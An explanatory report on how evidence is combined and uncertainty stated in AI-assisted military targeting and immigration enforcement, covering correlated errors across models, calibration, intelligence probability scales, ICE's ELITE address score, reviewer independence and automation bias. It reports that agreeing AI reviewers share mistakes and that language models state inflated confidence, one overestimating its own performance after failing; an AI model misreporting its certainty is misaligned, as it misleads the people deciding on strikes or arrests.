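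These were open models working on short problems, and some did better when they reasoned for longer. On two kinds of science problem, Gemma 4 31B adopted wrong answers 45% of the time when it reasoned least and 21% when it reasoned most.

### When several models agree

A headquarters might try to guard against such errors by having several models read the same file or one AI agent review another's work. Suppose two models each misjudge 20% of buildings. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of buildings and both wrong on 4%, so only about 6% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong.

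If two models are each wrong about 20% of buildings, and when one is wrong the other makes the same mistake 70% of the time, then both are wrong about 14% of buildings and both are right about 74%. Of the answers they agree on, 16% are wrong, which is barely better than the 20% for one model alone. Their disagreements are more useful. On the 12% of buildings where they differ, each is as likely to be wrong as right, so those are good cases to give to an analyst.

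Shao and colleagues cite *Correlated errors in large language models* (2025), by Kim, Garg and colleagues, for the finding that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when they have different developers and designs. A second model from another supplier may therefore provide less protection than it appears to, and this may not improve as models get better. The results on plausible errors also suggest that when two models tend to make the same mistake, each is especially likely to accept it from the other.

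The points above concern mistakes in reading the file. Models cannot correct an error in the file itself, just as analysts cannot correct a flaw in a photograph they share. For the same reason, five agents given different roles, such as "imagery expert" and "legal reviewer", are not five sources if they all work from the same summary.

### What AI could do better than staff

People also combine reports badly. Staff under pressure can't read 179 feeds, and the experiments described earlier found that people tend to treat dependent evidence as independent even when they can see the link. When Opus and Sol were given the error rates and the links between reports, they calculated the combined probability almost perfectly. They also gave no added weight to copies of a report, whether exact or reworded.

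Software can search far more widely than an analyst. It could look through every feed for reports about one building, including those filed under another spelling or as a different type of object, and show the baker's statement alongside the informant's. It could list every claim in a file that conflicts with another. It might also flag an unusual detail that appears in both the ally's report and the informant's, and suggest asking about the source of the ally's report. These checks need not be expensive. Shao and colleagues paid $99.45 to collect 57,600 answers from the four commercial models.

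Whether a system keeps track of where its reports came from depends mostly on its design. Each report can carry an identifier, its grade, the date of the observation and the identifiers of any reports it relied on. When software merges four reports into one object, it can keep all four records and display "four reports, one known origin, one dissent". A summary can link each statement to the reports behind it. A computer can carry these details through every step, whereas a person copying a report into a briefing slide often leaves them out.

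Someone still has to supply the origins of the reports. If the ally won't identify its source, the software can only record that the link is unknown. The numbers matter too. When the researchers withheld the error rates and described the dependence only in words, Opus matched the exact answer in 32% of cases and Sol in 44%. The comparison is harsh because the exact answer used figures that the models no longer had, but a targeting staff will rarely have those figures either.

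### What has been tested in military use

The experiments on double counting used invented yes-or-no cases, and those on plausible errors used school-like problems with known answers. Neither set involved intelligence reports, deception or a model connected to Maven. A model that overcounts copies in a simple case with every number supplied will probably also do so in a messy file, but it is less safe to infer that Opus or Sol would handle such a file well.

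There is very little public military evidence on how AI systems combine reports. Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO. They argue that these practices assume that testers can specify a system's inputs in advance, an assumption that fails when an agent chooses its own sources. They ran no tests and note that classified programmes may already fill some of the gaps.

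*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. But the number of strikes that Maven's software assisted remains classified, so outsiders can't separate its effect from changes in the wars. Meanwhile, its use is spreading. In October 2026, the US Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

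An armed force could test without much difficulty whether a system treats a reworded report as new evidence. It could take old files on buildings whose contents it has since confirmed, add a reworded copy of an existing report to half of the files, and see whether the system's ranking or summary changes. It could then add an independent report and check that the system gives it more weight than the copy.

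## What a confidence statement means and how readers take it

After software combines the reports on a building, the person deciding what to do often sees one number. In the warehouse case it was 0.87. A commander could easily read that as an 87% chance that the building holds ammunition, but it only measures how closely the building resembles known stores. People who work with these systems use "confidence" for four different things, and the number is of little use until the reader knows which one it refers to.

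### Four kinds of confidence

A classifier's score is the number that recognition software attaches to a label. A typical neural network produces a raw output for each label, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each output, and divides each result by the total so that the scores add up to 1. Suppose the raw output for the warehouse is 1.9 for "ammunition store" and 0 for "ordinary warehouse":

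e^1.9 / (e^1.9 + e^0) = 6.69 / 7.69 = 0.87

If further training doubled every raw output, the system would still rank the buildings in the same order, but the warehouse would score 0.98 on the same evidence.

A language model generates a statement of certainty, such as "I am 90% sure", in the same way as the rest of its answer. This stated certainty is separate from the probability that the model assigns internally to the words it produces, which developers can sometimes read.

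The probability of a claim is how likely it is given all the evidence, including the prior. After the informant's tip alone, the probability that the warehouse held ammunition was 40%.

Analytic confidence is an analyst's rating of how sound the basis for a judgement is. It can be high even when the probability is moderate. For example, someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times can be very confident that the chance of heads is about 50%.

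### Calibration

Scores are calibrated if they match how often the detections are correct, so that about 90% of detections scored 0.9 are correct. Testers check this by taking cases with known answers, grouping them by score and counting the correct ones in each group. The table gives invented results for a vehicle detector.

| Score | Detections | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 48 | 48% |
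| 0.7 | 100 | 61 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 70 | 70% |

This detector is overconfident, especially at the top of the scale, where users are most likely to act. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between score and outcome, is about 10 percentage points.

The scores are still useful for ranking, because detections with higher scores are right more often. Developers can also correct the scores, commonly by temperature scaling, which divides all the raw outputs by a number chosen to fit the checked cases before they are converted to scores. With two labels, dividing by 2.6 turns a score of 0.9 into 0.70 and a score of 0.7 into 0.58, and leaves 0.5 unchanged. These corrected scores are close to the shares in the table. But the correction can only be as good as the checked cases. If testers had checked only ten detections and found seven correct, the true share could plausibly be anywhere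 from 35% to 93%.

A well-calibrated system can still be uninformative. In a district where one warehouse in ten holds ammunition, a system that gave every warehouse a score of 0.1 would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between them. A useful system also needs discrimination, which here means the ability to give true cases higher scores than false ones.

Calibration measured in one place can fail in another, partly because the base rate differs. Suppose half of the vehicles in the test were military, and detections with a score of 0.9 were right 70% of the time. The likelihood ratio for that score is 70 divided by 30, or about 2.3. On a road where one vehicle in ten is military, detections with the same score would be right only 21% of the time. Staff who know the new base rate can correct for this, but not if the vehicles also look different, because the likelihood ratio will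 then have changed by an unknown amount.

Calibration also goes out of date. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for Britain's Alan Turing Institute, cites a finding that machine-learning models got worse over time in 91% of cases as new data drifted from the training data. It also describes a feedback loop in which a biased model influences what data people collect, then gives higher confidence scores on the new data because the data share its bias. A force that sends its drones wherever the model has flagged something, and retrains the model on what they film, could see the scores rise without any improvement in accuracy.

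### Language models' stated certainty

A well-calibrated language model can become less calibrated after further training. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that, before OpenAI trained the model to be a helpful assistant, the probabilities it gave to its answers on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those answers were correct. After that training, they matched much less closely.

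Tests of models' stated confidence have given worse results. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, a 2025 collection of very hard academic questions, Phan and colleagues prompted each model to give a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer. Every model in the original paper had a calibration error above 70 percentage points, because the models gave high confidence to answers that were nearly all wrong. The test probably exaggerates the problem, since the researchers had removed questions that models of the time could answer. Still, analysts are likely to want help with hard questions too.

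*Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash and colleagues, 2025) compared how well people and models predicted their performance on a task and estimated it afterwards. People tended to adjust their estimates after doing poorly, but the models often didn't. In one task, Google's Gemini predicted that it would recognise about ten of 20 hand-drawn sketches. It recognised fewer than one on average, but afterwards estimated that it had recognised about 14.

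Newer models have replaced these. In the experiment on double counting, two of them gave almost exactly the right probability when the prompt supplied every error rate. A targeting file rarely contains those rates, and without them a model's "90%" has to be checked against outcomes, just as a detector's score does.

Readers can misjudge how likely a model's answer is to be right even when the model's own estimate is good. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues had people read a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with its explanations, and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities the model had assigned internally. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated how accurate the answers were and were worse than the models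 at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

The researchers then changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal probability, so that the explanations sounded less certain when that probability was lower. Both gaps narrowed. This is encouraging because the information was already in the model and only the wording had obscured it. But the method depends on the internal probability being reasonably good, and the researchers tested it on questions with known answers. A fluent two-page summary of the warehouse file could make a commander more confident than the four reports would, even if every sentence in the summary were accurate.

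### Two judgements of 70%

Two buildings can each have a 70% probability of holding ammunition even if the evidence for one is much more fragile. Suppose the prior for each is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and the evidence for each has a combined likelihood ratio of 21. The odds for each then become 21 to 9, or 70%.

For the first building, the ratio comes from ten independent observations by different people and sensors, each about 1.36 times as probable if the building holds ammunition as if it doesn't. For the second, the whole ratio comes from one well-placed informant. If staff learn that one of the ten observations was worthless, the probability for the first building falls from 70% to 63%. If they learn that the informant made up his story, the probability for the second falls from 70% to 10%.

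Some new reports would affect both judgements equally. If a new witness makes a statement that is six times as likely for an ordinary warehouse as for an ammunition store, both probabilities fall to 28%. But the second judgement is weaker because a single discovery about its source could remove all of its support. A commander who sees only "70%" for both can't know that an hour spent checking the informant would be far more useful than an hour spent checking any of the ten observations.

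In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that "confidence" covers three things: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could differ about the probability, and how far new information could change it. In their survey experiment, each separately affected how national security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions. A reader who sees only "low confidence" cannot tell which of the three is the problem. For the second building, it would be more useful to write "this depends on one informant, whom we can question again on Thursday".

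### The American and British standards

The United States and Britain both have official scales for stating probability. The American scale is part of Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) traces the directive to reforms that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons. The British scale, the Probability Yardstick, appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

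| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | about 55–75% |
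| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |

The same word can cover different ranges on the two scales. After the informant's tip, the warehouse had a 40% probability of holding ammunition. An American analyst would call that "unlikely" and a British one would call it a "realistic possibility", and a minister reading both might think the allies disagreed. The British ranges also leave gaps, including one at exactly 50%. The gaps may encourage analysts to commit to one side, but they are awkward when the evidence is balanced.

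Both countries treat analytic confidence separately from likelihood. Directive 203 tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, as in "we have high confidence that an attack is likely". British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, using a tool that covers the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from, what effect it has and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. This explanation is probably the most useful part for a commander. The published guidance doesn't directly tell analysts to assess whether their sources are independent, though they could cover this under the information base.

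It is hard to tell whether an analyst has met such standards. Marcoci and colleagues gave 15 people the rubric that US officials use to check reports against Directive 203, trained them for two hours, and had each mark the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual markers agreed poorly, but the averages of several markers were much more reliable, and the researchers advise using at least three. The markers were postgraduates in the humanities, not intelligence officers, and they judged each report's reasoning as a whole, so the results for statements of uncertainty alone might differ. Even so, one reviewer's approval seems a weak guarantee that a report has expressed its uncertainty properly.

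### Words, numbers and false precision

Official scales only work if readers use them. In 2019 Wintle and colleagues tested whether they do in *Verbal Probabilities*, an online experiment in which 924 people read statements containing the terms from Directive 203. Without a guide to the numbers, people's interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time. When the text gave the range in brackets after the term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", 66% matched. Letting readers click through to a table or hover over the term for the range didn't help much. Printing the scale in an annex may therefore do little to help a busy commander interpret the terms correctly.

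Readers also mix up probability and confidence when they are given both. In *Communicating Uncertainty in National Security Intelligence* (2023), Irwin and Mandel reported two experiments with about 1,100 people, including 41 intelligence analysts. If an analyst calls an event likely but has low confidence in the judgement, readers should keep roughly the same central estimate and allow a wider range around it. In the experiments, the confidence term moved the central estimate more than it changed the width of the range, for both analysts and non-experts. Putting probability and confidence in separate sentences, as Directive 203 requires, may not be enough to prevent this mistake. If the range is stated explicitly, readers don't have to infer it from the word "low".

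Dhami and Mandel argue in *Words or Numbers?* (2021) that intelligence agencies should state probabilities as numbers. The UK government makes the usual objection that a figure such as 55% would look overly precise when most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data. This is a reasonable worry about the warehouse's 0.87, because nothing supports its second decimal place. But the objection implies that the extra detail in a number contains no information and that numbers mislead readers, and researchers can test both claims.

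Friedman, Baker, Mellers, Tetlock and Zeckhauser tested the first claim in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018). They rounded 888,328 forecasts of political events from a forecasting tournament to coarser categories, including ones that match the terms analysts use. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so the fine detail was not just noise. For example, "likely" on the American scale covers both 57% and 78%, and the forecasters could tell such cases apart. However, their questions had clear outcomes, and they could learn from their results. An analyst who never finds out what was in the warehouse may not have the same skill.

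In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested the second claim on national security professionals. Contrary to what critics of numbers had feared, those who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more open to gathering further information, than those who read verbal ones. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among the poorest performers. The objection therefore seems a weak reason to keep numbers from readers, but a stronger reason to show the people who write them how their past estimates turned out.

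Ranges can confuse people too. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, showed hospital staff forecasts of how many nurses a ward would need, with bands marking the 95% prediction interval. The staff often misread the bands and felt less confident in their decisions. The misreading is a problem, but the loss of confidence isn't necessarily one, since a planner probably should be less sure when a forecast is uncertain. Rollwagen and colleagues also cite an experiment on skin cancer screening in which users were better at judging when to rely on the AI if it expressed its uncertainty as a frequency. "Of 100 detections like this one, about 70 are correct" is longer than "0.9" but much harder to misunderstand.

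### British officials and AI-enriched intelligence

The Turing Institute study shows how senior officials react when a judgement depends on AI. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the UK signals intelligence agency, commissioned it. Between June 2023 and January 2024, Hughes and colleagues spoke to 30 people in interviews and focus groups and ran an election security exercise for 16 senior officials. The exercise used output from an imaginary but plausible classifier.

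The officials examined the AI's findings much more closely than they usually examine other intelligence. They were more willing to believe that it could detect an event than that it could explain the cause. They saw its output as a good reason to investigate further but not enough on its own for high-stakes action. All of them were uncomfortable with models whose reasoning nobody could interpret. Some wanted to know how developers had trained and tested the model, while others felt lost. Technically minded participants dominated the discussion. One participant said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

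Officials trusted an AI finding more when intelligence from other sources supported it and a person could interpret that intelligence. That is sensible if those sources are separate from the AI's inputs, but the informant's tip about the warehouse was not separate from them.

Hughes and colleagues also propose a way to simplify technical detail as it moves up the chain. An analyst would reduce measures such as error rates and the origin of the training data to the model's accuracy and its historic consistency. These would give a single rating of "statistical confidence", which would then influence the analyst's choice of a yardstick term and the statement on analytic confidence. A minister could use the result without technical training. But a rating of the model's past performance does not show whether today's conditions resemble past ones, or whether the model's inputs overlap with the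 other reports in the file, so the analyst would have to record those separately.

The study makes six recommendations:

- The office that sets standards for British intelligence assessment, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, should write guidance on describing uncertainty that comes from AI, and on when to tell decision-makers that analysts used AI.
- Reports should stay readable for non-specialists, with technical detail available on request.
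- The Intelligence Assessment Academy should work out what training analysts need.
- Decision-makers and their staff should be offered training in the basics of AI.
- Experts should offer short briefings just before high-stakes decisions that depend on AI.
- The government should set up a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in intelligence analysis.

The British guidance on uncertainty published in March 2025, eleven months after the study, does not mention AI. The agencies may have internal instructions that do. The study also excluded tactical and operational decisions and intelligence shared by allies, so it didn't examine a case like the warehouse. Its officials knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than usual. A targeting officer with a queue of candidates and no expert in the room may ask for much less assurance than they did.

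### ELITE's address score

Officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) already use ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), a tool Palantir built for the agency. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, from January 2026, describes the tool based on an internal user guide and an officer's sworn testimony. ELITE shows people on a map, and when an officer selects someone, it displays a dossier that includes an address, the source of the address and an "address confidence score" out of 100. The guide has two example scores, 98.95 and 77.25.

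According to the guide, the score depends on where the address came from and how recent the data is. The sources include the Department of Health and Human Services, the citizenship and immigration service, and CLEAR, which may be the commercial database sold by Thomson Reuters. Fortune's *ICE allegedly uses Palantir tool tracking Medicaid data* (2026) reports that the health data comes from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Neither the formula nor any error rate is public, so it is unclear whether 77.25 means that about 77 out of 100 such addresses are right, or only that the address scored 77.25 points under some set of rules.

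The two decimal places suggest a precision that would be very hard to achieve. To measure an accuracy of about 99% to within a hundredth of a percentage point, ICE would have to check about four million addresses. The officer who testified was more modest about the tool, saying that "the app could say 100 percent, and it's wrong", according to a letter in which members of Congress demanded details of ELITE (Office of Rep. Goldman, 2026).

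The entry for Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting (ELITE) in the Department of Homeland Security's 2025 list of its AI systems does not mention the score. DHS says that language models only extract addresses from documents such as criminal records and warrants, and that officers review the results, which are not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. DHS therefore decided that ELITE was not a high-impact use of AI. If the score is a simple formula based on source and date, it may not count as AI, but that makes no difference to an officer who relies on it. An address that a language model misread could also get a high score if it came from a recent document in a trusted database.

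Accounts conflict on how officers use the score. In a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Palantir (2026) said that ELITE finds the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final removal orders, and is not for picking out places where many such people might live. But the officer testified that ICE would go to a denser area rather than a house with a single pin and a 10% likelihood. Both statements could be honest, because Palantir was describing the tool's purpose and the officer his work.

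If officers do choose areas this way, calibration matters. Suppose an apartment complex has 40 pins, each with a score of 90. If the scores are calibrated, about 36 of the 40 people live there. If addresses scored 90 are right only 70% of the time, about 28 do, and officers who knock on every door will disturb about 12 households while looking for people who live elsewhere. Many records can also go out of date at once, for instance if a landlord has cleared a whole building, so officers could find far fewer than 28.

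Even a perfect address score would establish only where a person lives. ELITE plots people with an "immigration nexus". According to an officer's testimony quoted in Techdirt's *ICE Officers Admit To Arrest Quotas During Court Testimony*, that could mean any past contact with immigration officials and could include a naturalised US citizen. The user guide tells officers to confirm that a person is removable before acting, and Palantir says the tool includes data that helps them do so. In the Oregon case where the officer testified, the judge found that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed in showing that ICE had made unlawful warrantless arrests. According to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, the problem was that officers had not properly assessed whether people were likely to escape before officers could get a warrant. An address score,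 even one of 98.95, does not measure the likelihood of escape.

### Rewriting the score of 0.87

The warehouse's 0.87 is a classifier's score that nobody has calibrated, and it reuses the other three reports, so it should stay out of the calculation. That leaves the prior of 10%, the reports from the informant and the ally, and the night deliveries. With an even chance that the ally copied, the two reports have a combined likelihood ratio of about 8.7. The deliveries have a ratio of 1.5:

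odds of 1 to 9 × 8.7 × 1.5 = 13.1 to 9, or 59%

The probability is 50% if the ally copied the informant and 86% if it has its own source. The informant's ratio of 6 is also uncertain, because it comes from a search of only 70 buildings, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 to 15. If the ally copied the informant and the ratio is 2.4, the probability is 29%. If the ally has its own source and the ratio is 15, it is 94%. The 59% estimate leaves out the baker's statement that the building holds flour, because he has no record from which to estimate a ratio. If he is four times as likely to say this about a flour store as about an ammunition store, the estimate falls to 27%.

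A commander could use a statement like this one:

> The warehouse is likely to hold ammunition (59%, with a plausible range of 29% to 94%). Our analytic confidence is low. An informant and an ally both report ammunition, but the ally may be repeating the informant. Aerial images show trucks unloading at night, which would also be normal for a bakery. The computer's score of 0.87 reuses these reports and is not further evidence. The informant reported 12 days ago, the ally reported 10 days ago, and the images are 9 days old. We don't know when the informant was last inside. A baker across the road says the building holds flour. We have not used him before, and the 59% does not include his statement. If he proves reliable, the figure could fall to about 27%. We have asked the ally where it got its report. The figure rises to 86% if the ally has its own source and falls to 50% if it used our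 informant.

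## When a human check adds evidence

Before anyone acts on a statement like the one about the warehouse, other people usually review the case. An intelligence officer checks the file, a legal adviser reads it, a validation board discusses it and the commander approves it. If all four reviewers could have made the same mistake, their approvals are much weaker evidence that the target is right than they seem.

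### Four reviewers

Suppose each reviewer misses a wrong target 20% of the time, and a target goes ahead only if all four approve. If their misses are independent, the chance that all four miss the same error is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16%

Now suppose the reviewers catch errors by looking the building up in a register, and for 20% of the wrong targets the register has the same mistake as the file. If all four use that register, they all miss the same 20%. Out of 10,000 wrong targets, they would let through 2,000, although each is as careful as before, while four independent reviewers who each miss 20% would let through 16.

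Most real reviews are somewhere in between. The middle column of the table assumes that each reviewer misses 20% of all errors, including 5% that everyone misses because the shared record doesn't show them. It also assumes that reviewers miss the other errors independently.

| Reviewers | All misses independent | 5% of errors hidden from everyone | All use the same record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
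| 2 | 4% | 7.4% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.1% | 20% |

In the middle case, the second reviewer helps a lot and the fourth hardly at all. Even a hundred reviewers would miss 5% of errors, so the fourth reviewer's hour would be better spent checking the shared record. If reviewers all rely on an outdated entry, like the one described in accounts of the Minab strike, they can all miss the error, however many of them there are.

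Staff can weigh an approval like any other report. If a reviewer approves every correct target and 20% of wrong ones, an approval has a likelihood ratio of 5. One approval would raise the warehouse's probability from 59% to 88%. Four would raise it to 99.9% if they were independent, but only to 88% if they were all based on the same record. An approval from a reviewer who approves everything has a ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. These figures assume that the reviewers consult evidence not already included in the 59%.

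Extra reviewers also sometimes object to correct targets. If each of four reviewers independently rejects 5% of correct targets, and one objection is enough to block a target, together they block about 19%.

### What makes reviewers' errors independent

A reviewer's most obvious need is different data. Someone who rereads the warehouse file might notice that an officer confused two buildings or left out the baker. But rereading the informant's report won't reveal whether he lied. A reviewer who asks the ally about its source, or finds a recent photograph of the street front, can catch errors that don't show in the file.

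Reviewers also make more independent judgements if they don't know what earlier reviewers decided. Suppose the second of two reviewers sees the first one's approval and simply follows it half the time. When the first has missed an error, the second misses it 60% of the time instead of 20%, and the share of errors that both miss rises from 4% to 12%. An objection made despite an earlier approval can carry extra weight, as in the example of the two crash investigators.

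Time limits what a reviewer can check. Officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names, which was not enough to find out who was carrying the phone. When time is short, reviewers tend to check whatever is already on the screen, which the previous reviewer also saw.

Finally, a reviewer needs the authority to object. Suppose a junior officer notices 80% of wrong targets but keeps quiet about half of them because the commander is impatient. She then approves 60% of wrong targets, and the likelihood ratio of her approval falls from 5 to 1.7. The commander can't see this, because her approval looks the same whether she had no doubts or kept her doubts to herself.

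### How people count repeated sources

A reviewer with time and authority still has to notice when reports overlap. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested whether people account for overlap when they know exactly how it arises. Participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate answers.

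Four computers each generated an unbiased estimate. In one task these were 12, 9, 10 and 0, with an average of 7.75. One group saw these four numbers. Another group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, where the last three were averages of the 12 with each of the other estimates. This group could recover the original estimates, for example by doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12 to get 9, so both groups had the same information. But anyone who averaged the four numbers this group saw would get 9.88 instead of 7.75, because the 12 is part of all of them.

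The median answer was 8 in the group that saw the separate estimates and 9.1 in the other. The overlap significantly shifted people's answers in nine of ten such tasks. Everyone had first passed a quiz on how the computers produced the numbers. Most people either corrected for the overlap almost completely or ignored it. Tripling the payment made them spend longer on the task but didn't improve their answers.

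Double counting nearly disappeared when participants had only two computers and two numbers to combine. On a scale where 0 means full correction and 1 means none, Enke and Zimmermann's appendix gives a median of 0.68 for the original task and 0.00 for the simple one. The median rose to 0.25 when participants saw more messages built from the same two estimates, although the arithmetic was no harder. Most people also answered correctly after working with both the overlapping and the separate versions of the full task. They could evidently do the sums but often didn't realise they needed to. A reviewer might therefore handle two visibly linked reports quite well but still double count in a file of 30.

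People also make this mistake without doing any arithmetic. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave 240 American adults invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four positive articles that quoted four different experts, another read four that all quoted the same expert, and a third read only one positive article. Everyone also read one negative article. Compared with the group that read a single positive article, agreement on a 100-point scale was 15 points higher with four experts and 13 points higher with one expert quoted in all four articles, so repetition was almost as persuasive as independent support. Participants could generally remember which experts the articles had quoted.

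These readers may have a defence, since several journalists might choose the same expert because she is the best. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with student essays on a Swedish tax proposal and got much the same result, although students could hardly have verified the experts' claims.

Yousif and colleagues found that people discount repetition when the claim is about something a source can witness directly. The difference may be partly reasonable, because readers may assume that economists who agree are using the same data anyway, whereas separate witnesses to an event each add an observation. In targeting, three people who each say they saw ammunition crates are like the witnesses. Three agencies that each "assess" a building to be an ammunition store are more like the economists, and a reviewer may not think to ask what they based their assessments on.

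Later work suggests that people notice when sources depend on each other if someone makes the dependence obvious. Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”* describes research by Saoirse Connor Desai, a psychologist at UNSW in Australia, in which the illusion shrank when people learned how the original sources had used evidence to reach their conclusions. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults judged 60 claims after reading mock social media posts. Almost all moved towards the consensus. On average, participants found independent agreement slightly more convincing, but only 23% did so consistently.

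Two studies examined whether intelligence analysts revise a judgement when they learn something new about a source's reliability. In one, analysts had only a few pieces of intelligence, and each source was rated either reliable or unreliable. In the other, they had more sources, rated on a five-point scale. Analysts seemed less likely to change their judgement significantly when they had a lot of information, though it is hard to tell whether the number of sources or the scale mattered. The result fits the experiment with the computers, and it is worrying when a judgement depends on one informant. If he turns out to have lied, a reviewer who has a lot of other information may barely lower a probability that should fall sharply.

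### Advice from a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military-themed experiment on it, which surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then usually recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or change it.

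Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much. That may be right, but the rate includes changes that corrected a mistake. Participants also had good reason to take advice, because the task was hard. In practice rounds without a time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would have given 2.5.

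Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer by looking at the aircraft.

The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the rounds with advice, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. In the rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups. Training may explain this gap, as the researchers suggest. But the cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the civilians, and adjusting for practice scores may not remove the whole effect of that skill difference.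 The cadets were also volunteers who received a small course credit, and they took the survey three years after the civilians.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure apparently includes people who already had the right answer and had nothing to change. If it counted only real rejections, people would have rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, because only about half of the advice was correct. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

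Cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training", and 4.6% when it was still being tested. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is usually sensible, but the experiment made advice right or wrong at random, so the description was no guide to whether the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues should therefore be more cautious about interpreting the result as well-calibrated trust. A reviewer who relies on a supplier's description of its tests could also be trusting a description that doesn't indicate whether the advice is correct.

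This task is more like air defence than like reviewing the warehouse. Air defence operators identify aircraft in seconds, and Horowitz and Kahn mention two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile system's automated identification contributed to three deaths. In the easier rounds, a participant who doubted the advice could resolve the doubt by looking again, but someone reviewing the warehouse can't see inside it. The experiment also couldn't measure what people overlook when a machine gives no warning, such as a family that the software never marked.

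Real systems should also be right far more often than the one in the experiment, and that accuracy may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system gets 10% of its nominations wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. Reviewers then miss errors in 4% of all nominations. If a better system gets 5% wrong but less careful reviewers catch only 20% of the errors, the figure is still 4%.

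AI can also make a human analyst better. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 29 German soldiers on a master's course in intelligence 30 minutes to analyse 50 news articles about the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria. Fourteen had an AI tool that answered questions from the articles, summarised them and labelled names and places, while the other 15 had an ordinary keyword search. Seven experienced analysts, who worked without the AI functions and took almost four hours on average, provided the answers used for scoring.

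The soldiers with the tool scored 18.2 on average, compared with 11.5 for the others. Those with the tool also gave probability estimates closer to the experts', though they were no more confident. The clearest gains came on questions with short factual answers. Scores did not improve significantly on questions that needed a longer argument, although with groups this small a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected.

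This task is much closer to target development than identifying aircraft is, because the soldiers had to find relevant reports among distracting ones and cite a source for each answer. But the study covered one case, used only text and involved no decision to strike. The scores measured agreement with experts who had read the same articles, so an error that appeared throughout those articles could have counted as correct.

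The AI search got both trick questions wrong. One asked which other nations had taken part in the US air strike that followed the gas attack, when none had. Nitzl and colleagues explain that the search always finds some passage that could serve as an answer. A reviewer who checked the result by asking the same tool again would probably get the same passage. Reading the full cited article would take longer but would be much more likely to reveal the mistake.

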